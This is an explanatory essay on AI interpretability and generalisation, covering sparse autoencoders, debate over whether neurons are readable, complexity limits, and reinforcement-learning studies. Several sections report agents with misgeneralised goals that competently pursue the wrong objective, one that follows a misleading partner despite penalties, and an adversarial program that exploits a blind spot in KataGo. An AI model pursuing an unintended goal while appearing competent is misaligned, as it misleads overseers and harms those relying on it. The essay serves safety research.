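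This arrangement makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron's activity is positive for a cat and negative for both a car and a bridge. Researchers call the positive and negative ranges of a neuron's activity its two poles, so this neuron's negative pole represents two unrelated things. Cars and bridges share it only because each had to be assigned a direction. If real networks were like this, a list of what each neuron responds to would reveal little about how they work.

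### Trying to undo it with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping features. It takes the first network's activity a at some layer and computes a much longer list of numbers h, then uses h to rebuild the activity:

h = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Dh

Training adjusts W, b and D to make this quantity small:

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σh

The first term keeps the rebuilt activity â close to the original. The second pushes most of the numbers in h to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature. In the example above, h could have three numbers, one for each feature. Given the activity (1, 0), a suitable autoencoder would produce h = (1, 0, 0) and rebuild the activity exactly. If W simply contained the three directions, it would turn the activity for a cat and a car into (0.5, 0.5,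 0). The autoencoder would then identify the right features but rebuild the activity at half its size.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated how much such errors harm a language model's predictions. When researchers replace the activity at one layer with a good autoencoder's version of it, the predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The model was evidently using something that the autoencoder had left out.

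The features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared under other starting weights. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of autoencoders, along with features that never activate and features that duplicate each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls mechanisms described through such features "underdetermined". This is a serious problem for the plan to list every component of a network and check that none is dangerous, because retraining the autoencoder would produce a different list.

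Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random numbers in place of the weights. The random copies had learned nothing, so there should have been nothing in them to discover. The researchers had a language model describe what activated each feature, then judge from the description alone which marked words had activated it. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

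Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each input word with fresh random noise, so the test was not simply too easy. They suspect the structure comes partly from the text, since most words are rare and a random network may preserve that pattern. The random copies produced many features that activate on only one word, which are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. Autoencoders may therefore find things a network has learned, but a high readability score is not good evidence that they have.

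Autoencoders also assume that each feature is a direction. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, researchers moved a model's internal state in a straight line from one position of a simulated car to another. Along the way, the output became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. The model had learned the car's position along a curved path.

### The argument that networks are already clean

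In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had never needed to untangle networks. He calls this a working hypothesis and reinterprets evidence he had helped to collect.

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He now blames faults in the network's design, along with weak tools. He retrained it with ordinary improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to read. He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the smaller networks should have responded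 to more unrelated things.

The original evidence also included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons read the car feature back out, as in the worked example. Cammarata reports that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron simply responded to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

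Neurons in language models had seemed even harder to interpret. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Using better tools, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand 2–4%.

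Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Superposition predicts that the things sharing a neuron are an arbitrary selection, while recursive generalization predicts that a chain of connections links them. A determined reader can find some connection between almost any two things, so examples from finished networks are weak evidence. Watching neurons develop is a better test. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw their responses spread to reasonable, closely related things.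 His 90% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from preliminary audits and, he says, depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what the reader regards as one thing.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had returned to neurons before him, showing in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) adds some theoretical support, proving that if neurons cannot have negative activity and activity costs energy, the best possible code gives each neuron a single meaning. The two neurons in the superposition example violate the first condition, as do those in Qwen3-32B, which have negative poles. Korznikov and colleagues found that training a network to be sparse makes its neurons easier to describe, which suggests that ordinary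 training leaves room for improvement.

Shone and Dunlap also found that what a neuron contributes can be clearer than what activates it. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A standard automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

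### Counting the neurons behind a prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports measurements to support the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few groups of neurons called experts. They switched off all but the most active neurons in these experts. With 320 of 4,096 neurons left on, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

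They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested, and used the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activity, based on the description, repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.
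- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the weakest, because most random passages look nothing like the text that activates a given neuron. The other two are harder to achieve with a vague or mistaken description. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

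All of this came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose:

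| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes its always-on expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this also happens in the model Goodfire tested.

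These results are compatible, since a larger network uses its neurons more selectively but still involves more of them in each prediction. The totals may overstate what a person would have to read, because they include everything needed to keep predictions nearly unchanged across all kinds of text. For example, Shilov and colleagues could switch off all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in six layers and largely preserve the prediction of the word after "an", although they left the other layers intact. Those ten were the six that favour vowels and four that matter for many kinds of prompt.

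### What the critics dispute

Newsroom America reports three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought it made the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

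Measurements by Tigges and colleagues weakened Potts's first point, and practical results also bear on his second. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons are useful for detecting harmful text, though not a breakthrough. They generally do better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

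Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have one main function, and Hilton estimates how much of a whole model's workings anyone can explain. Both could be right, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still be unable to explain how the model as a whole works.

Nanda's view fits the approach his team at Google DeepMind described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, when he and his colleagues wrote that they had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular problems. Readable neurons could make solving such problems easier without making complete understanding likely. Cammarata concedes that he has no full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

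### What mathematics rules out

Even if every neuron were readable, some questions about a network might take too long to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer three questions about a single output of a decision tree, a weighted sum and a neural network, all with on-off inputs.

In the braking network, take a wet road with a car 50 metres ahead:

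1. What is the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision? One change is enough, such as a dry road.
2. What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the others are? It is the wet road and the car within 60 metres.
3. If some inputs are fixed, how many of the remaining combinations lead to the same decision? With only the wet road fixed, it is two out of four.

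With three inputs, anyone can check all eight combinations. With many inputs, the answer depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of combinations | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Here "fast" means that the number of steps grows at most as some fixed power of the model's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are at least as hard. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method solves every case of any problem in the table that isn't marked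 "fast".

Questions about a network can be hard to answer because networks can encode logic puzzles. The braking network's first unit, max(0, x + y − 1), is positive only when x and y are both 1, so it computes "and". Similar units compute "or" and "not", and together they can represent any logical formula. Finding out whether any input would change such a network's output can therefore mean finding out whether any input makes a formula true. The table also complicates the case for readable models, since finding the shortest reason for an output can be hard even with a decision tree.

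In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find circuits, the groups of units that carry out a particular job. They proved that for many versions of the problem, finding the smallest circuit is intractable, and so is approximating it. Some more modest goals are achievable. For example, a fast algorithm can find a circuit that does the job and contains at least one unit it needs, though the circuit may be larger than necessary.

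These are worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, but the networks people train may be much easier than the worst ones. Computers routinely solve large practical instances of logic problems that are NP-complete in general. The results therefore give a reason to doubt that any method will be guaranteed to work on the next network, but they do not show that trained networks are opaque by nature.

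Several explanations can fit the same neural network, and more computing power would not solve this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained them on simple logical tasks such as exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods always give the same answer but go through different intermediate steps. The researchers found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same network's internal states. All of these explanations passed the usual tests.

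The choice between explanations matters most when repairing a network, because different explanations can point to different parts to fix. It can also matter for prediction when a network is too large to search exhaustively. Researchers can then check explanations on only some inputs, and two explanations that give the same predictions on those inputs may give different predictions on others.

### From single neurons to whole decisions

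A person who knew what both hidden units in the braking network detect would still need the final weights to learn that either one is enough to make the car brake. That is one more step with two units, but for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, it could mean combining 286,000 neurons. If 3% of them were unreadable, as Cammarata's audit of a different model suggests, about 8,600 neurons would remain unexplained. Those neurons may be important. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks, the ones that were easy to interpret were no more important than the confusing ones.

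Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a language model's computation small groups of neurons can explain. They looked for groups that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly across ten million prompts, then tested them on new prompts. A group counted as an explanation if removing it changed the prediction and removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers did not. They found thousands of groups, including one of eight neurons for addition. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group explained the contribution of at least one layer. Only 3.3% had an explanation that covered twelve or more of the model's 32 layers. Better searches may raise these figures, but some computations may not depend on small groups. The tests left out attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another.

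Most of this evidence describes how networks handle ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears in use. That requires knowing how neurons combine in situations that the descriptions were not based on. When the 60-metre sensor fails on a wet road with a car 20 metres ahead, both of the braking network's hidden units behave as their descriptions suggest, but the network does not apply the brakes.

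## Does success in training show that an agent will cope with new situations?

In the braking network, one broken sensor creates a situation that nobody tested. An agent that learns by trial and error may meet millions of situations before anyone relies on it, so its success in training could be much better evidence that it will cope with new ones. Researchers have tested this mostly in video games, where they can change one thing at a time and a failure harms nobody.

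### Memorised routes

CoinRun is a game in which a program generates every level. The agent starts at the left, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the game in 2019 in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the agent has learned things that hold only for its training levels.

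Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that much research evaluates agents only in the environment they learned in. They studied agents that play Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, earns reward the first time it covers each one, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. Every game starts from the same position and the enemies move the same way each time, so an agent can score well by repeating one good route.

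The researchers built a copy of the game that they could alter. In one test they filled in one line segment before play began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. They also added a segment, filled in up to four, removed some enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, or moved the player's starting point. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting points. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment.

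Most of the altered games were not inherently much harder than the original. Agents that Witty and colleagues trained on games with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, and agents trained with varied starting points earned 90%. But agents trained on the game with fewer enemies earned only 14%, so a low score in that game is harder to interpret.

The agent's estimates of its future reward gave no warning of trouble. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and the estimates were too high about as often as too low, but in the altered games they were always too high. If an engineer had programmed the agent to hand over control whenever its estimate was low, it might therefore have stood still without handing over.

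Training for longer did not help, as the original agent generalised slightly worse once its training reward had levelled off than it had earlier. The most effective change was to start each training game with 50 random moves, which forced the agent to play from many different positions. This almost doubled its reward both in the altered games and in games it took over from people.

### A coin at the end of every level

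These results suggest that developers should train agents on more varied levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that even great variety is not enough if all the levels share one accidental feature. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the monsters and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

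Two rules fit everything that happened in training: "get the coin" and "go right". A coin is worth 10 points. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that an agent following either rule always survives, and that one following "go right" picks up a moved coin by accident half the time. If a share p of the training levels have a moved coin, the average rewards per level are:

get the coin: 10

go right: 10·(1 − p) + 5·p = 10 − 5p

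When p is 0, both rules produce the same moves and earn 10 in every level, so more training on such levels does not favor the intended rule. When p is 1, as in the test, "go right" earns only 5. The agent learned "go right", which seems easier for a network to learn than "get the coin".

When p is 0.02, "go right" earns 9.9. A developer watching the average reward would hardly notice the difference, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that moving it more often reduced it further. The signal is clear in the few levels that matter, because an agent that misses the coin there gets no reward, but averaging over all the levels obscures this.

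Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and almost 100 million levels. With the coin always at the end, their agent failed in the same way. When they placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. Agents needed more variation in another game, a maze where they had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco's team trained them with the cheese somewhere in a region at the top right. Until the team made that region quite large, the agents still used location as a guide when the cheese was elsewhere.

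### Scores that look like partial success

An agent's score in new situations is easy to misread without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned the right goal.

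With so many levels, chance cannot explain the remaining 3.63 percentage points, but skill at avoiding monsters could. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion by making the coin invisible, which hardly changed their agent's reward. Testers therefore learn little about an agent's goal from its success rate unless they know what an agent without that goal would score.

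In training the coin always lay next to the wall at the end of the level, so instead of "go right" the agent might have learned another wrong rule, "go to the wall". Langosco's team tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right.

The critic, a part of the trained system that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, had learned something different. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

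Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy called ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. ACE compared pictures from training with pictures from 50 new levels, for which it had no rewards, and produced two candidate goals that matched "get the coin" and "go right". A person could look at one picture for each candidate and choose the right goal. After further training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, a clear improvement. However, the method works only if the intended goal is among the candidates and a person can recognise it.

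### Following the wrong guide

Researchers deliberately created the CoinRun failure, but Shah and colleagues also describe a failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

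Shah's team then gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, incurring repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course. But following the partner had never been a mistake in training, so the agent had no experience of abandoning a bad partner.

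When the researchers instead turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck and usually scored about zero, whereas competently following the wrong partner led to a large negative score. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore do more damage than a breakdown, and it is harder to notice because the agent appears competent.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples show that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not how common it is. They suggest changing features that stay fixed in training and measuring what share of them cause this kind of failure.

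### Go programs with a blind spot

Programs such as KataGo learn the board game Go by playing millions of games against themselves, and the best play far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

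The attacking program is not good at Go. In its best-known strategy, it lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo detects the danger only when it is too late to save the ring. The same strategy worked against other leading programs, and expert human players learned to win with it without help from a computer.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. These were training on hand-made positions that contained the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found new versions of the ring strategy.

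KataGo's record was evidence of strength, but like the 3/n bound, it applied only to familiar conditions, in this case opponents that played roughly as KataGo did. The blind spot matters more when someone is looking for it. Two ordinary players might never produce a dangerous ring, but an opponent who knows the trick will produce one in every game. An agent that handles payments or reads e-mail from strangers faces a similar risk, since some of the people it deals with will search for its weaknesses.

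Wang's team found the blind spot without having to understand KataGo's weights. Their attacker learned which moves worked by trial and error, using KataGo's responses. This partly answers the objection that testers must think of every dangerous situation themselves, because a program can search for such situations. But Tseng's results suggest that training an agent on examples of a weakness found this way may not remove the underlying fault.

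### Uncertainty that training never rewards

A cautious agent would notice that it was in an unfamiliar situation and try something else. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), by Dibya Ghosh and colleagues, offers an explanation for why training seldom produces such agents. The explanation depends on the difference between fully and partly observed tasks. In a fully observed task, such as chess, the agent can see everything that matters for its next move. In a partly observed task, such as poker, something important is hidden, so a good player has to gather information or hedge.

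Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training makes a fully observed task effectively partly observed. Several versions of the world are compatible with what happened in training, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. Even if the current observation contains the answer, the agent has not learned to recognize it.

One of their illustrations is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names it. Each wrong guess costs a point, and the episode ends when the agent is right. On training pictures, the best policy is to give the correct label immediately. Now suppose that for a new picture, the evidence from training leaves a 60% chance that it shows a shirt and a 40% chance that it shows a coat. Three policies give very different results:

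- Always guessing "shirt" never succeeds if the picture shows a coat, which happens 40% of the time.
- Guessing "shirt" and then "coat" takes 0.6·1 + 0.4·2 = 1.4 guesses on average.
- If the agent cannot remember its last guess, it does best to choose at random each time, saying "shirt" about 55% of the time. This takes just under 2 guesses on average.

Ordinary training favours the stubborn policy, because an agent that has learned the training pictures gets each one right on its first guess and never benefits from having a second guess ready. Similarly, the agent that followed the wrong partner should have treated it as unreliable after the first penalty, but it had trained only with reliable partners.

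Ghosh's team proposed training several policies on different parts of the training data and using their disagreements as a sign of uncertainty. This improved results on new levels in a standard collection of generated games. But it would probably not have solved the CoinRun problem, because policies that share a mistake do not disagree about it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from several random starting points, and they all went to the right.

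Armstrong and colleagues came closer to hedging with a version of ACE in which no human chose between the two candidate goals. This version maximised the average of the two, so it tried both to get the coin and to reach the end. It collected 65.42% of the coins.

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) gives a related reason for poor generalisation: an agent cannot explore all of a large environment during training. If this is a main cause, agents should do much better when their training covers every kind of state they will meet. Research on planning problems gives some support for this prediction.

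### Policies that do generalise

A planning problem describes a situation as a list of facts about objects, such as "block A is on block B", and specifies a goal and the permitted actions. A domain is a family of such problems with the same rules but different numbers of objects. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) tested whether reinforcement learning on small problems could produce a policy that solves much larger ones. The learned policies solved all or nearly all of the test problems in six of the ten domains.

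The following results come from training that considered every possible next state. In the tests, the policy always moved to the most probable state it had not yet visited.

| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack blocks into a tower | 4 to 7 blocks | 8 to 17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Carry balls to another room | 1 to 9 balls | 12 to 50 balls | 20 of 20 |
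| Take lift passengers to their floors | up to 8 floors and 5 passengers | up to 59 floors and 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
| Visit cells in a grid | up to 9 cells | 16 to 100 cells | 24 of 24 |
| Collect rewards among obstacles | grids 3 to 10 cells wide | grids 15 to 25 cells wide | 12 of 15 |
| Collect spanners and tighten nuts | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |

The policy is a graph neural network, which *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) describes as a standard choice for this purpose. It computes a list of numbers for each object and updates the list using the facts that connect that object to others. It applies the same weights to every object, so it can handle 50 balls as easily as five.

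Ståhlberg and colleagues explained most of the failures. When collecting rewards, the agent sometimes had to reach one more than 30 steps away, but a network with 30 layers cannot work out distances that long. In a parcel-delivery domain, this type of network cannot determine whether a vehicle carrying a parcel is in the parcel's destination city. The researchers had also trained the policy to find the shortest plans, but no compact rule produces those for every delivery problem. After they added the missing fact about the vehicle's location to the description and trained the policy to reach the goal without going in circles, it solved all 22 delivery problems, up from 8.

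The spanner policy failed for another reason. Its training probably included too few dead ends, such as leaving behind a spanner that the agent would need later. A version of the training that calculated every state's exact value, which is possible only in small problems, produced a policy that solved every test.

These results show that deep reinforcement learning can generalise far beyond its training problems, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Training drew its starting points evenly from all the states of each small problem, whereas the Amidar agent saw mainly the states along its own route. Performance fell when the agent followed longer paths from each starting point. The inputs also named every relevant object, so there was no equivalent of the grass beside Pomerleau's road.

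Perhaps most importantly, the test problems were larger than the training problems but had the same rules. The method needs an exact description of those rules to list the possible next states. Such a description might exist for a warehouse, but nobody has one for city traffic.

The planning research also offers an alternative to testing an agent or looking inside it. The researchers explained the delivery failure using mathematical results about what any network of that design can compute, rather than by studying individual weights. This kind of analysis can be done before training starts, but it shows only what a network cannot learn, not which of the remaining rules it will learn.

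### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which rule an agent would learn. They first trained 12 agents to find one object each, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then trained 96 copies of these agents to find a second object, making 108 agents in total.

The researchers placed each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to find, and tested each agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not required the agents to choose between such objects, so they could have behaved erratically.

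The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that a larger difference in scores meant a stronger preference. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs of objects correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This figure measures how well an agent's choices in some new mazes predict its choices in others, not how well its training predicts those choices.

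Training also affected the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When both objects were red, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned less about the second object's shape.

To predict these preferences from the training history, the researchers developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million weights, with ten variables, the same as the number of colours and shapes. It then simulates training by adjusting these variables step by step in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. For an agent trained on a single object g, starting from zero, the predicted value of another object x is approximately

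v(x) = (1/τ) · (x·M·g) / (g·M·g)

Here x and g list the features of the two objects, and M is a table showing how much training on one feature increases the value of another. The number τ reflects how reliably agents pursue their goals. If a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1)

where the 1 allows for reaching neither.

For an agent trained to find a red cross, the published table M gives a denominator, g·M·g, of 12.57. The numerator is 7.87 for a blue cross and 3.66 for a red diamond. The blue cross therefore gets 63% of the original goal's value and the red diamond 29%, so the method predicts that the agent will prefer the blue cross. Brown and Young's agent, trained on a red cross, did strongly prefer crosses to red objects.

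They estimated M and the other settings, 57 numbers in all, from the choices of 298 agents, including 190 trained in mazes that also contained a distracting object. On the data used for fitting, again excluding near ties, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of pairs. The figure was 79.03% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects.

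A stricter test is to predict the choices of agents that were not used in the fitting. For new training histories, the average error was 0.153, where zero is a perfect prediction and treating every outcome as equally likely gives 0.368. A version that considered only the last goal in an agent's training had an error of 0.207, so including the earlier stage improved the predictions. The method also predicted agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one, though the error rose to 0.185, about half the error from treating every outcome as equally likely.

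### What this means for looking inside

Brown and Young predicted much of how agents would behave in unfamiliar mazes without examining the agents' weights or internal activity. Their results count against a strict version of Sharkey and colleagues' claim that accurate prediction in new situations is "arguably impossible" without understanding a network's mechanisms.

But to learn how features carry over, the method needed data from hundreds of similar agents in the same kinds of mazes where it was meant to predict behavior. A hospital cannot train 298 dosing agents and let each one treat patients in unusual conditions. The developer of a large language model can afford only a few full training runs, and the situations its agents face are not made up of ten known features.

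Findings from one set of agents may also not apply to another. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents usually paid more attention to shape than to colour. Langosco's team had trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young tested only one network design and one training algorithm, and they trained each agent from a single random starting point, so their results cannot show how often two agents with the same training history would develop different preferences by chance alone.

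The method's accuracy would also be too low for many high-stakes uses. When an agent reached one of two objects, the method was wrong about which one the agent usually chose in about one pair in five. The method is better suited to showing a developer which preferences a training plan is likely to produce, so the developer can change the plan or test those preferences first.

In CoinRun, the most useful thing to know was that the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. Anyone who noticed this could have tested the agent by moving the coin in a few levels, without studying the network or fitting a model. But training has many fixed features, most of them harmless, and a developer with one expensive agent and no similar agents to compare it with cannot vary them all. Looking inside the network would be valuable if it could show which of these features the agent depends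 on.

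## Do explanations of single decisions tell people what an agent will do?

An engineer who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong rule can start by asking why it took a particular action. Most tools for explaining agents explain single actions, for example by marking the parts of the screen that affected the decision. Such an explanation helps people predict what the agent will do in new situations only if it describes the agent accurately and people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with video games.

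### How to make a saliency map

Early saliency maps for game-playing agents relied on gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps generally poor and proposed another method:

1. Run the network on a frame of the game and record the score it gives each action.
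2. Blur a small patch of the frame, which removes information from that patch.
3. Run the network again and measure how much the scores change.
4. Repeat this across the frame, and colour each area by the size of the change.

Their agents also had a critic that estimated future reward, so they made a second map from the changes in that estimate. Like LIME, the method needs only the network's outputs.

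Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, cover whole objects instead of blurring patches. If Q(s, a) is the return that the network expects from action a in frame s, and s′ is the same frame with one object painted over in the background colour, the object's saliency is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

A positive value means that the object makes the action look better to the network.

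The same procedure works on the braking network. On a wet road with a car 20 metres ahead, all three inputs are on. Switching off the 60-metre sensor lowers the final sum from 5 to −5, so the car doesn't brake. Switching off either of the other inputs changes nothing, so the map would mark only the 60-metre sensor. This is a useful hint, because the network does fail when that sensor breaks. But someone reading the map might also conclude that the wet road is irrelevant, even though the network would brake without that sensor if the road were dry.

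### Maps that barely depend on the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed testing a saliency map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and making the map again. For example, the gradient explanation of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot help explain what the network has learned.

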